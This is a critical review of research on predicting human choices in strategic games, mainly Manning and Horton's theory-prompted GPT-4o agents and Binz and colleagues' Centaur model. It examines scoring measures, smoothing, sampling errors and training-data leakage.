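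These controls show that fitting alone isn't enough, but they are easy to beat because prompts about Caesar or a personality type have nothing to do with undercutting. A harder comparison would use prompts that also lead agents to adapt to the rules and make varied choices, such as prompts based on risk aversion or on noisy choice without levels.

### What the language model adds to the levels

The next table compares the agents with simple numerical forecasts, using KL divergences for the three versions over the ten separate numbers. The figures for the baseline and the fitted agents are Manning and Horton's, and the others are calculated from the students' choices.

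| Forecast | Basic | Costless | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline agent | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Every number equally likely | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Cognitive hierarchy model with a tau of 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Arad and Rubinstein's fitted mixture | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Fitted agents | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Same weights, levels applied by formula | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

The baseline agent does worse than a uniform guess in all three versions, so a large reduction in its error is a modest achievement. Compared with the uniform guess, the fitted agents reduce the divergence by 44%, 75% and 66%. (The exact size of the baseline's error also depends on smoothing. Two students chose 12 in the costless version and nobody did in the basic one, so the divergence between those groups would be infinite unless Manning and Horton had added some probability to every number.)

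The fitted agents also beat the cognitive hierarchy model in the costless and cycle versions, although they had the advantage of data from the basic game.

The forecast in the last row uses no language model. It takes the weights from the table of prompts and assumes that an agent told to vary between several levels chooses each equally often. Level 1 requests 19, level 2 requests 18 and so on, and an agent given the prompt about lower numbers picks evenly from 11 to 15. Because the prompts define level 0 as taking the largest guaranteed amount, which is 20 in every version, the forecast is the same for all three games. It still predicts the two validation games about as well as the GPT-4o agents, so there is no sign in these games that the language model's ability to read new rules improved the predictions.

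The formula probably succeeds partly by luck. It puts about a third of players on 19 and 20, whereas fewer than a fifth of students chose those numbers in the basic game, and students' choices shifted towards them in both variants. Arad and Rubinstein's mixture fits the basic game much better than the formula but predicts the variants much worse. The GPT-4o agents may have benefited in the same way. Because people's choices shifted in the same direction in both variants, validation on them can't distinguish agents that adapt to the rules from agents that favour high numbers.

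### Four new games

For a cleaner test, Manning and Horton wrote four new games and preregistered the prompts, the weights and the design. All the agents played before any people did. Three games follow the basic, costless and cycle versions but use the numbers 1 to 10, points instead of shekels, and a bonus of 10 instead of 20. The fourth is a basic game with the numbers 1 to 7. Manning and Horton recruited 1,000 people on Prolific, and the 955 who passed a validation check each played one game. They received a dollar for taking part and had a 10% chance of being paid their points in dollars.

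In every game, the fitted agents' KL divergence was 53% to 73% lower than the baseline agent's. The match was closest in the 1–7 game, where the divergence was 0.16. Each of the three sets of agents without a theory failed to improve on the baseline in at least two of these games. The agents told always to pick one number had been given numbers from 11 to 20, which are not options in the new games.

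The ranking depends a little on the measure. Manning and Horton repeated the comparison with four other distances, and the fitted agents won on three of them in every game. On the fourth, the Earth Mover's distance, the baseline was slightly better in the costless game. This distance measures how far probability would have to move along the number line, so it penalises a forecast of 9 only lightly when people choose 10, whereas the KL divergence ignores how close the numbers are.

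The agents predicted the Prolific players' choices better than the original students' choices did in the basic and cycle games, and in one of the two they halved the divergence. In the costless game, the students' choices predicted better. The 1–7 game has no counterpart among the older games, so the comparison isn't possible there.

Human data from such similar games was easier to beat than it might seem, because the groups behaved differently. In the basic 1–10 game, the most common choice was 8, whereas the students' most common choice was 17, which corresponds to 7. In the costless version, the most common choice was 10, whereas the students' was the equivalent of 19. Manning and Horton suggest that something about the setting, or people's beliefs about how others reason, may explain the difference, since players with fixed levels of reasoning would play the old and new games identically.

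That is true if level 0 chooses the highest number, but the incentives differ. Each step down still gives up one unit, while the bonus is only half as large. Against an opponent who chooses at random, requesting 19 in the old game earns one shekel more on average than requesting 20. In the new one, choosing 9 earns 9 points plus a one-in-ten chance of 10 more, which on average equals the 10 points from choosing 10. The equilibrium also moves closer to the top of the range, with 40% on 7, 30% on 8, 20% on 9, 10% on 10 and nothing lower. The old choices therefore come from different people and from a game in which undercutting earns more. There are also few of them, and the KL divergence heavily penalises a small sample for numbers that nobody happened to choose.

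This experiment gives good evidence that the fitted agents improve on GPT-4o without instructions. It gives less evidence that they improve on theory, because it includes no forecast from equilibrium or from a numerical model of levels. Manning and Horton add such benchmarks in a later test on a large random sample of games.

### Dividing money among two or three people

In an appendix, Manning and Horton apply the construction method to social preferences, with human data from a 2002 study by Charness and Rabin. They use six dictator games for fitting. In each game, one person chooses between two divisions, for example 400 for the other player and 600 for themselves, or 700 for the other player and 300 for themselves.

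The prompt gives each agent ratings from 1 to 10 for concern for the total payoff, self-interest and dislike of inequality. Manning and Horton tried 20 sets of ratings for three agents, five chosen at random and 15 by Bayesian optimisation. The best set was (7, 10, 10), (3, 1, 3) and (1, 10, 2), with each agent's ratings in the order above. The first agent cares strongly about all three, and the last is plainly selfish.

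For validation they used 20 two-stage games from the same study, in which Person A either accepts a given division or lets Person B choose between two others. They then preregistered predictions for eight new three-player games. In one, the chooser can take a dollar and leave the others 75 cents each, or take 50 cents and leave them a dollar each. A new group of 494 people on Prolific each made three such decisions.

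The next table gives the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the predicted and actual share of people choosing one of the two options. The last column shows the error from predicting an even split every time, calculated from the published human choices.

| Games | Baseline agent | Fitted agents | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six dictator games (fitting) | 0.42 | 0.20 | – |
| Two-stage games, Person A | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
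| Two-stage games, Person B | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| New three-player games | 0.259 | 0.206 | – |

The two-stage games provide the best evidence. The fitted agents were closer to people than the baseline was in 31 of 40 decisions. For Person B, they also did much better than an even split. For Person A, they did only slightly better than an even split, and the baseline did far worse than both.

In the eight new three-player games, the error fell by 21%, and the fitted agents matched or beat both the baseline and a control without theory in five. People divided fairly evenly in seven of the games and chose unanimously in the other. A forecast of an even split in every game would be off by 0.5 in the unanimous game, but its average error would still be below the agents' 0.206 if the shares in the other seven were within about 16 percentage points of 50% on average. The agents may therefore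 have done no better here than a forecast that ignores the games.

The control used the same procedure with ratings for love of the television show *New Girl*, passion for taxidermy and swimming ability. No combination in the search fitted the six dictator games better than the baseline, and the chosen combination had an error of 0.264 in the three-player games. Fitting to six games is an advantage over the 11–20 application, which used only one, because meaningless prompts are much less likely to fit six games by chance.

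### The choice of words

Turning a theory into prompts requires choices that the theory doesn't settle. For the level-k model, these include whether to describe levels singly or in ranges, whether to mention human biases, and whether to have the agent reason before it answers. The prompt about lower numbers isn't part of the model. It describes an agent like Arad and Rubinstein's random choosers, but with a preference for low requests that suits this particular game.

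Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much such decisions matter when language models stand in for people answering questionnaires. He varied the language model, its settings, the personal details in the prompt and how the questions were presented, which gave 252 defensible combinations. Their agreement with 85 people's answers varied substantially, and combinations that did well on one criterion often did badly on another. When he reanalysed a published study in 66 alternative ways, the correlation between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

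Manning and Horton preregistered their final tests, so they couldn't adjust the wording of their prompts after seeing how people played the new games. But preregistration doesn't show how well other reasonable wordings would have done. A researcher who applies the method to a new theory has to write new prompts, and can't know whether they will work as well as Manning and Horton's ten.

Manning and Horton acknowledge that a theory can be worded in various ways and that its boundaries are often unclear. They reply that any forecast for a new setting requires an "inductive leap", which plain instructions at least make visible. Economists face the same problem when they apply a theory to a new policy. This is a fair defence of using prompts, although a numerical model has the advantage that anyone can check how its predictions follow from its assumptions.

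Both researchers have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software ran the simulations, and Horton is an economic adviser to Anthropic. They thank the economist Tyler Cowen and the Mercatus Center for funding. A post on Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, praised the first version of the paper (*Pathbreaking paper on AI simulations of human behavior*, 2025). The simulations used the software's default settings, GPT-4o and a temperature of 1, which makes it less likely that the researchers chose the language model for its results.

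### Whether a good fit supports the theory

Manning and Horton suggest that if a prompt based on a theory matches human behaviour across many related settings, this might be evidence for the theory. A variant of the 11–20 game shows why the settings have to differ in the right way. Its numbers appear in a row of boxes that runs from 19 down to 11, with 20 at the right-hand end. A player wins the bonus by choosing the box just left of the opponent's.

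If level 0 takes 20, level 1 now chooses 11, level 2 chooses 12 and level 3 chooses 13. Choosing 19 would require nine steps. Yet people mostly choose 19 and 20. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) confirmed this with 72 students in Virginia in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*. Each student sent a teammate a message arguing for a choice, and research assistants used the messages to classify the students' reasoning. Of the 31 students they placed at level 0, only 12 suggested 20 and eight suggested 19. The other 11 suggested numbers from 12 to 18. The more strategic students' beliefs about level-0 play also differed from the usual assumption and from what the level-0 students did.

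Manning and Horton's prompts build in the assumption that level 0 takes the most guaranteed money. If their fitted agents followed the instructions literally in this variant, about 71% of them would choose 11, 12 or 13. If they instead chose 19 and 20, as people do, they would match the human data by departing from the theory in their prompts. In the ordinary game, 19 is both the level-1 choice and a large sum of money, so a good match between agents and people doesn't show whether people choose 19 because of level-1 reasoning or because of the money.

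### Newer language models

Language models differ in whether an instruction such as "think one step ahead" makes them reason exactly one step ahead. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested four recent models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They designed games in which each level of reasoning, up to at least level 9, leads to a different choice. In their version of the 11–20 game, players choose a number from 50 to 70 and win 24 for undercutting the other player by exactly two, or 8 for undercutting by exactly one. In another game, with five players in a ring, the choices from level 0 upwards are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15 and so on, so an agent can't succeed by subtracting the same number each time.

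When the prompt described how deeply the opponents reasoned, the language models generally responded at the right level. Their errors came from miscounting the steps of reasoning, not from miscalculating a best response. They did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past choices. This weakness doesn't affect Manning and Horton's agents, because they receive their levels in the prompt.

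These results suggest that a newer language model could follow a level-k prompt more exactly than GPT-4o did. That would make the agents easier to interpret, but not necessarily better at forecasting. Manning and Horton fitted the weights to the way GPT-4o varied between levels, so a model that varied differently would need new weights. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also treats the category of game as the main influence on the level a language model adopts. If that is right, the same instruction could produce different depths of reasoning in different kinds of game.

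The baseline may also have improved. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the distance between human choices and those of Qwen3 models in the 11–20 game falls from 0.637 for the 4-billion-parameter model to 0.062 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Other model families do not improve as steadily with size. Where the baseline is already close to human choices, fitted instructions have much less error to remove.

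None of this work repeats Manning and Horton's procedure. Their prompts, weights and human data are enough for a direct replication. It would only require running the ten prompts through a newer language model, once with the old weights and once with new ones.

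## The test on 1,500 games sampled from a large family

Researchers who write their own test games can unintentionally favour their method. To guard against this in a larger test, Manning and Horton defined a family of 883,320 games, drew 1,500 at random and predicted how people would play them. They used the agents they had fitted to the basic 11–20 game months earlier, with the same ten prompts and weights. After exclusions, they had one choice each from 4,249 people, spread over 1,490 games.

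### Six parameters

In every game, two players each choose a whole number. They earn points for their own number and sometimes a bonus that depends on both numbers. Six parameters define a game.

| Parameter | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Lowest number allowed | 1 to 20 |
| Highest number allowed | 5 to 20 above the lowest |
| Points for a player's own number | the number itself, one or two points more, one or two points less, or a "costless" rule |
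| Size of the bonus | 1 to 20 points |
| Gap | 1 to 4 |
| Bonus rule | one of 11 |

Four bonus rules use the gap. Under these rules, a player earns the bonus by choosing a number exactly that far below the opponent's, exactly that far above it, exactly that far from it in either direction, or further from it than that. The other seven rules award the bonus when the two numbers are equal, when they differ, when both are the lowest number allowed, or when their sum is even, odd, equal to the highest number allowed, or less than that number. The family includes the basic 11–20 game.

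For example, suppose players choose from 5 to 14, earn two points less than their number, and each win 10 more if their numbers are exactly three apart. (The paper's own example uses a gap of six, which isn't among its listed parameter values.) Choosing 14 guarantees 12 points. Choosing 11 earns 9, plus the bonus if the opponent chooses 14 or 8.

In the cognitive hierarchy model with a tau of 1.5, level 1 chooses 14, level 2 chooses 11 and all higher levels choose 14. With the random players included, the model predicts that 55% of players choose 14, 27% choose 11 and about 2% choose each of the other numbers. Equilibrium theory makes no single forecast. In one symmetric equilibrium, both players use the same strategy of choosing 14 with probability 65% and 11 with probability 35%. In another, they choose 13 with probability 65% and 10 with probability 35%.

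Most games in the sample have more than one equilibrium, and one has 10,051 symmetric equilibria. Manning and Horton selected one equilibrium per game using a version of Harsanyi and Selten's procedure, which favours equilibria that are better for both players, or safer for a player who is unsure what the other will do.

The participants came from Prolific. Each read the rules of one game, calculated the points for a hypothetical outcome and then chose a number. They received 50 cents, and a randomly selected 1% also received a dollar per point, which came to 23 dollars on average. The fitted agents and the baseline agent each played every game 100 times, and the frequencies of their choices served as forecasts.

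### Three people per game

The score compares the probabilities that two forecasts gave to people's actual choices. If m people played game s, and person j chose y_j, the game's average log-likelihood ratio is

Λ_s = (1/m) · Σ [ln P_agents(y_j) − ln P_rival(y_j)]

The overall score is the average of Λ_s over the n games. A positive score favours the fitted agents, and e raised to the power of the score gives the ratio of probabilities.

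This estimate is unbiased for the whole family under three assumptions. First, the researchers draw the games at random, and every game has some chance of being drawn. Second, they assign people to games at random, and those people choose independently. Third, neither forecast gives zero probability to anything people might do, and the log ratios have a finite variance.

The variance of the overall score is

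(1/n) · [variance of the true Λ between games + average of (variance within a game / m)]

Testing more people per game reduces only the second term in the brackets, while testing more games reduces the effect of both terms. With a fixed budget, it therefore makes sense to test many games with a few people each.

Three people's choices, however, give very little information about any single game. In the example above, suppose the forecast is that 80% of choices follow the first equilibrium and 20% are random. The number 14 then has a forecast probability of 54% and the number 12 has 2%, compared with 10% each under a uniform guess. If three people choose 14, 14 and 12, the equilibrium forecast scores 0.59 higher than the uniform guess. If one of the people who chose 14 had chosen 10 instead, it would score 0.51 lower than the uniform guess. The published standard errors imply that the scores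 of individual games have a standard deviation of about 0.7 in the comparison with the baseline agent and 1.1 in the comparison with the cognitive hierarchy model. Both are larger than the average differences.

### The results

The fitted agents predicted people's choices better than every rival did. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Rival forecast | Average log difference | Probability ratio | Approximate 95% interval for the ratio | Games in which the agents did better |
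|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline agent | 0.43 | 1.54 | 1.48–1.59 | 72% |
| Cognitive hierarchy model, tau of 1.5 | 0.39 | 1.48 | 1.40–1.57 | 64% |
| Selected Nash equilibrium | 0.32 | 1.38 | 1.31–1.46 | 62% |
| Every number equally likely | 0.20 | 1.22 | 1.18–1.26 | 64% |
| One number picked at random | 1.44 | 4.21 | 4.0–4.4 | 90% |

Manning and Horton consider the percentages of games won conservative because having so few people per game adds noise, which pulls the percentages towards 50%. That would be true if the noise were symmetric, but log ratios can be very skewed. A forecast that concentrates on one number gains a lot when a person chooses that number and loses when they choose any other, so it can lose most three-person games even if it is as good as its rival on average. The average differences don't have this problem.

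The results hold across most kinds of game. The agents beat the baseline agent in significantly more than half of the games under all 11 bonus rules. They also did so against the cognitive hierarchy model and against equilibrium under all but two rules, and against the uniform guess under seven. They never did significantly worse than any rival under any rule. Whether both players could win the bonus or only one made no clear difference, although the paper's grouping of the rules is slightly uncertain. The paper lists the rule about numbers further apart than the gap as one that only one player can win, but a screenshot from the experiment shows both players receiving the bonus.

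The agents' advantage over the uniform guess also grows with the number of options, by 0.017 for each additional option. That implies an advantage of about 0.07 in games with six options and 0.33 in games with 21. A uniform guess becomes less accurate as options are added, so any forecast that identifies a few popular options has a larger advantage over it in large games.

### What a uniform guess would have achieved

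The table also shows that the uniform guess, which treats every number as equally likely and requires no knowledge of game theory, predicted better than the baseline agent, the cognitive hierarchy model and equilibrium. The agents beat the uniform guess by only 0.20. Subtracting this from their margins over the other three shows that the uniform guess beat those three by about 0.23, 0.20 and 0.13 respectively.

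A uniform guess would have achieved about half of the agents' advantage over the baseline agent and the cognitive hierarchy model, and two-fifths of their advantage over equilibrium. The rest must come from information about which numbers people choose. In a game with ten options, a ratio of 1.22 is like giving the chosen number a probability of 12.2% instead of 10%.

Manning and Horton also report how often people chose the most likely numbers under each forecast, before any smoothing. The last column is calculated from the range of game sizes.

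| Share of people who chose | Fitted agents | Baseline agent | Nash equilibrium | Cognitive hierarchy | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast's top number | 24% | 17% | 30% | 29% | 9% |
| One of its top three | 53% | 39% | 50% | 50% | 26% |
| Any number with nonzero probability | 94% | 82% | 46% | 100% | 100% |

Equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy model were better than the agents at predicting the single most likely choice. Ties may slightly inflate equilibrium's result, because a mixed equilibrium can give several numbers the same highest probability. Both scored worse than the agents, however, because they put too much probability on their top predictions and too little on everything else. The agents' forecasts included every person's choice in 86% of games, while the selected equilibrium did so in only 18%.

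The agents' success is still real, because a good forecast of a group must capture how varied its choices will be. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore reject top-choice accuracy as a measure, since it ignores the probabilities given to all the other actions. But the agents' advantage over theory comes from better-judged uncertainty, and there are simpler ways to add uncertainty to a theory than running a language model.

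The choice of score matters too. In *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers don't agree on how to score such models. They set out conditions that a measure should satisfy and recommend squared error, a bounded measure. The log score is unbounded, so a few choices that a forecast gave almost no probability can outweigh many good predictions. Squared error would penalise equilibrium predictions less harshly and would work without smoothing.

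### How much randomness to add

To avoid zero probabilities, Manning and Horton mixed each forecast with a uniform one:

smoothed forecast = (1 − ε) · original forecast + ε/K

where K is the number of options and ε is 0.2 in the main analysis. They left the cognitive hierarchy model unchanged because its level-0 players already make 22% of its choices random. They justify the 20% by earlier estimates of random play, which include Arad and Rubinstein's 32%, and they repeat the analysis with 5%, 10% and 30%.

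The agents beat every rival at all four levels, but by widely varying margins. The next table restates the published differences as each forecast's advantage or disadvantage against the uniform guess.

| Random share (ε) | Fitted agents | Baseline agent | Cognitive hierarchy (not smoothed) | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.11 | −0.56 | −0.20 | −0.82 |
| 10% | +0.15 | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.46 |
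| 20% | +0.20 | −0.23 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 30% | +0.22 | −0.13 | −0.20 | +0.05 |

With 30% randomness, equilibrium overtakes the uniform guess, and the agents' advantage over equilibrium shrinks from a ratio of 1.38 to 1.18. At that level, adding more randomness still improves equilibrium's predictions quickly but barely improves the agents' predictions.

A rough calculation suggests that with an ε of 0.5, the smoothed equilibrium would beat the uniform guess by roughly 0.2, much the same as the agents. About 54% of people chose a number to which the equilibrium gave no probability. For them, the smoothed equilibrium gives ε times the probability that a uniform guess does. With an ε of 0.2, their choices lower its score relative to the uniform guess by 0.54 · ln(1/0.2), or about 0.86, and everyone else's raise it by about 0.74. With an ε of 0.3, the loss is 0.65 and the gain 0.70. With an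 ε of 0.5, the loss would be 0.37, and the gain would be about 0.6 if it kept falling at a similar pace.

A forecaster could not have used these people's choices to pick 50%, so this doesn't overturn the result. However, a forecaster could have estimated the amount of noise from older games, as Wright and Leyton-Brown did when they fitted the chance of a random choice. The agents beat equilibrium with a conventional amount of noise, but it is uncertain whether they would beat it with noise fitted to earlier data.

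The fitted agents' advantage over the baseline agent is more robust. Smoothing also improves the baseline, but even with 30% randomness it scores 0.34 less than the fitted agents. The instructions and weights clearly improved GPT-4o's forecasts in games that were not used in the fitting.

### Weak and missing rivals

The cognitive hierarchy model scored poorly partly because Manning and Horton used a tau of 1.5, which they took from Camerer and colleagues. With a tau of zero, every player is at level 0 and the model is identical to the uniform guess. The best tau for these games would therefore do at least as well as the uniform guess, and would reduce the agents' advantage from 1.48 to 1.22 or less. Nobody could have known the best tau beforehand, but Wright and Leyton-Brown had already estimated a tau of 0.73 from ten experiments. With that value, 48% of players choose at random instead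 of 22%, and the model would probably have scored better here.

This version of the model also has no noise above level 0. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) tests several models on the distribution of play in 466 games, with the uniform guess as the baseline. Adding logit noise to the cognitive hierarchy model greatly improves its predictions. Even a one-parameter model of level-1 players with logit noise predicts the distributions well. The larger test included neither of these two models.

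Manning and Horton preregistered every comparison except the one with the cognitive hierarchy model, which they added after readers of the paper's first version suggested it. They had little room to bias the result because they took tau from the literature instead of fitting it. But they already had the human data when they chose which version of the model to use and decided not to add more noise to it.

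They also didn't compare the agents with a trained machine-learning model, and they give two reasons. Such a model would need a large, representative set of games, which they didn't have, and it would need retraining whenever a new rule appeared. The first reason is fair. The second applies to an algorithm that takes the six parameters as inputs, but every game in the family can be written as an ordinary payoff table. GameNet and ElementaryNet accept payoff tables of different sizes, so a researcher could train either on the older experiments and apply it to these games without retraining. A researcher could also use the 4,249 new choices to train an algorithm on some of the games and test it on the others. Because that algorithm would learn from the same family of games, its results would show how much of the predictable variation the agents fail to predict.

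Two further comparisons would show where the agents' success comes from. One would weight the ten prompts equally, to measure what fitting the weights to 108 students contributed. The other would calculate the prompts' levels by formula, as was possible in the 11–20 games. Manning and Horton's prompts define a level-0 thinker as someone who takes the most guaranteed money, which always means the highest number. Each further level could then be calculated from the payoffs, with ties split evenly. They argue that no mechanical rule identifies the levels across such varied games, because the highest number isn't always the obvious starting point, but their prompts already fix that starting point. Without this second comparison, we can't tell how much the language model added to the theory it was given.

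### Which games the intervals cover

The paper gives the number of games as 883,320, but it should be 883,200. Each combination of a bonus rule and a gap allows 20 values for the lowest number, 16 for the highest number, 20 for the bonus, and 6 points rules, which makes 38,400 games. Seven bonus rules ignore the gap and count once each, and the other four use it and count four times each. That makes 23 combinations, and 23 · 38,400 = 883,200. The difference of 120 games has no practical effect.

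A more important problem is that Manning and Horton meant to give every game the same chance of being sampled, but a mistake in removing duplicates changed the probabilities. They report a probability of about 0.086 for each of the seven rules without a gap, or 60% in total. The four rules that use the gap must therefore have had about 0.10 each (the paper prints 0.010). These four rules account for 16 of the 23 groups of games, or 70% of the family, but only about 40% of the sample. A game without a gap was thus about three and a half times as likely to be sampled as a game with one. The costless points rule was also underrepresented, with 9.5% of the sample instead of 17%.

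Manning and Horton understate this departure from uniform sampling when they call it very minor. They correctly state that their estimate applies to the family under the proportions they used. The intervals therefore cover a weighted average in which games without a gap count for much more than their share. Suppose, for example, that the agents beat the uniform guess by 0.10 in games with a gap and by 0.26 in the others. The sample would then give the reported 0.20, but the average with every game in the family counted equally would be 0.15.

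The direction of the results probably holds, since the agents didn't do significantly worse under any rule. The sizes of the ratios are less certain. Because the sampling probabilities are known, anyone with the data could reweight the games, though this would make the intervals roughly one-sixth wider.

An interval for an average also doesn't show how well the agents will predict the next game, unlike the forecast intervals that Andrews and colleagues calculated for lotteries. The interval applies to people like these Prolific participants, to these forecasts from GPT-4o and to the chosen amount of smoothing. In every game in this large family, players choose a number, earn points that depend on it and may win a single bonus. In more than a third of the games where the bonus depends on the sum equalling or staying below the highest number, nobody can win it, and choosing the highest number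 is best. The random sampling gives no guarantee for bargaining, auctions or games whose choices aren't numbers.

### Training data and memorised answers

A test of a language model can also mislead if the test material overlaps with the model's training text, because good scores may then reflect memorisation. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) call this training leakage in *Large Language Models*.

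They found clear signs of leakage in GPT-4o, the model that Manning and Horton used. They gave it the first half of the descriptions of 10,000 bills from the United States Congress, and it completed 344 of them exactly. When they told it to ignore anything after the date of the bill, it still completed 330. With 10,000 financial headlines, a similar instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73. GPT-4o also predicted correctly whether a bill passed the House in 91% of cases and the Senate in 93%, but so few bills pass that always predicting failure would have been right slightly more often. The exact completions are therefore much better evidence of leakage.

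Leakage biases a test if the researcher's sample contains more memorised material than the population of interest. Ludwig and colleagues show that the bias depends on how far the following ratio, for each text r, departs from 1:

probability that r was in the training data, given that the researcher sampled it / probability that r was in the training data

If a researcher collects famous published experiments, the ratio is above 1, because well-known texts are more likely both to be collected and to have been used by the developers. Drawing texts at random from a fixed list makes selection independent of whether the developers used them, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the bias disappears.

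Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, single out Manning and Horton's test as an example of this solution, in which a researcher declares a finite set of scenarios, samples from it at random and compares the forecasts with human choices. The estimate is valid for that set even if the language model has memorised some of the scenarios. Such tests are rare. In a review that Hullman and colleagues cite, only one of 53 studies comparing language models with human subjects tested predictions in new scenarios.

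Any memorised answers would still appear in a random sample, about as often as in the whole family. If GPT-4o had memorised human choices in half of the games, the estimate for the family would still be correct, but it would be a poor guide to other games. Such memorisation is unlikely because Manning and Horton generated the games by combining parameters, and apart from the 11–20 game and a few like it, there were no published human choices to memorise. GPT-4o may well have learned about the 11–20 game and level-k reasoning from its training data, but the test is partly meant to measure how well it applies that knowledge to new games.

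Using a closed model also makes the test harder to repeat. OpenAI doesn't disclose GPT-4o's training data, and Ludwig and colleagues cite evidence that its answers to the same prompts changed from month to month without announcement. They recommend open models with fixed, published weights. Researchers can still check the recorded forecasts against the human choices, but new runs of the same agents may produce different forecasts.

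Even a forecast with a small average error can mislead a researcher who uses it in place of human data. Hullman and colleagues explain that the errors may be related to what is being studied. They cite a simulation in which a language model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet the 95% confidence intervals from a regression on those labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time. In these games, an economist might want to know how a larger bonus changes people's choices. If the agents reacted too strongly to the bonus, the economist could get the wrong answer even if the agents predicted choices better on average than every rival. Hullman and colleagues recommend collecting some human choices and using them to correct the simulated ones.

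## Language models prompted or trained without a theory

Manning and Horton gave their agents a theory because the language model alone predicted people's behaviour badly. Another remedy is to train the model on more human behaviour. Most theories cover one kind of decision (prospect theory covers gambles but not learning or cooperation), and researchers have to choose a theory for each new game and put it into words. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of writing about how people behave, and researchers can train it further on choices from many experiments. A game that is out of domain for a model fitted to a few matrix games might then resemble something in the language model's training data. Zhu and colleagues' network needed no theory once it was trained on enough two-by-two games, and broader data might make theory unnecessary for games in general.

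### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried this with 160 psychology experiments. Their data set, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. They rewrote the experiments in ordinary language, as transcripts of each person's session that include the instructions and everything the person saw and chose. Most of the experiments are about learning and individual decisions. In "bandit" tasks, for example, people choose repeatedly between options whose payoffs they have to discover.

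Binz and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with downloadable weights. They left its original weights unchanged and added a small correction to each layer. Where a layer used to turn an input X into XW, it now produces

Y = XW + α·X·L₁·L₂

Training adjusted only L₁ and L₂, two thin matrices that together add 0.15% to the model's parameters. The training error included only the human responses, so the model learned to predict choices rather than the wording of the instructions. One pass through the data took about five days on a single processor, and longer training led to overfitting.

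The next table gives the average negative log-likelihood of people's choices under the resulting model, Centaur, and its rivals. Lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

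In the first test, Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants in each experiment. Centaur gave these participants' choices about 15% more probability than Llama did, and it beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. For the new cover story, they used a magic-carpet version of a task that Psych-101 presents with spaceships and treasure. The new structure was a bandit task with three options, whereas Psych-101 only has bandits with two options or more than three. The new domain was logical reasoning, with questions based on the American law school admission test.

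The middle two comparisons give Centaur an advantage, because Binz and colleagues fitted each specialised model to the single most similar experiment, while Centaur learned from all 160. In the three-option task, the specialised model was hardly better than a uniform guess, which would score 1.10. Fine-tuning clearly helped in the logic test, but Centaur's predictions there may still have been poor. The real admission test offers five answers per question. If the experiment did too, and the average covers only those answers, a uniform guess would score 1.61 and beat Centaur.

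### Strategic tasks

Little of this evidence comes from games. One experiment is a social prediction game, in which participants watch a player in four classic economic games and predict that player's choices. The player is either a person or an artificial agent with matching statistics. In the participant's role, Centaur predicted the human players with 64% accuracy and the artificial ones with 35%. People in the original study were also better at predicting the human players. Binz and colleagues present this result among their tests on familiar experiments, so it isn't evidence about new games.

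The only games among Binz and colleagues' fully held-out tasks come from *Playing repeated games with large language models*, where people played two, the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes (in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes). They report that Centaur predicted choices well there too. Neither game was in Psych-101, but both are famous, so Llama's training data certainly included descriptions of them. Both were also played repeatedly, so Centaur could use a person's earlier moves. Binz and colleagues list economic games among the domains they still want to add to the data.

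### Shortcuts and missing theories

Centaur can see a person's earlier choices. People tend to repeat themselves, so a model with this access can predict the next choice without understanding the task, as Kolumbus and Noti's networks did without any payoff information. Xie and Zhu (2025) raise a worry of this kind in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. Another critique, carried by Neuroscience News, is that the model's fundamental limitation is in understanding instructions. One way to check is to remove or falsify the instructions and see how much worse the predictions become.

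Binz and colleagues partly answer this question by letting Centaur play three tasks from start to finish, basing each choice on its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In one bandit task, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and did a similar amount of deliberate exploration. A model that only copied the last choice would be unlikely to manage this, but the test again used familiar experiments.

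Other critics doubt that we can learn anything about the mind from Centaur. Science (2025) reported objections that it can recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. *Centaur: A model without a theory* praises Psych-101 as a resource but objects that the model lacks a theory. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that nobody can interpret a fine-tuned model's results without examining its training data closely. A forecaster can accept a model that doesn't think like a person if it predicts well, but the digit recall suggests that human-like behaviour can break down on tasks outside the range of the training data.

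Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a finished theory as the next step, and they give an example with people who chose between two products using four expert ratings. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, produced a verbal rule that people choose the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. Written as a formula, this rule scored 181.7 on a measure of misfit, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted much better than the rule did, and replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of its two parts, which scored 71.7.

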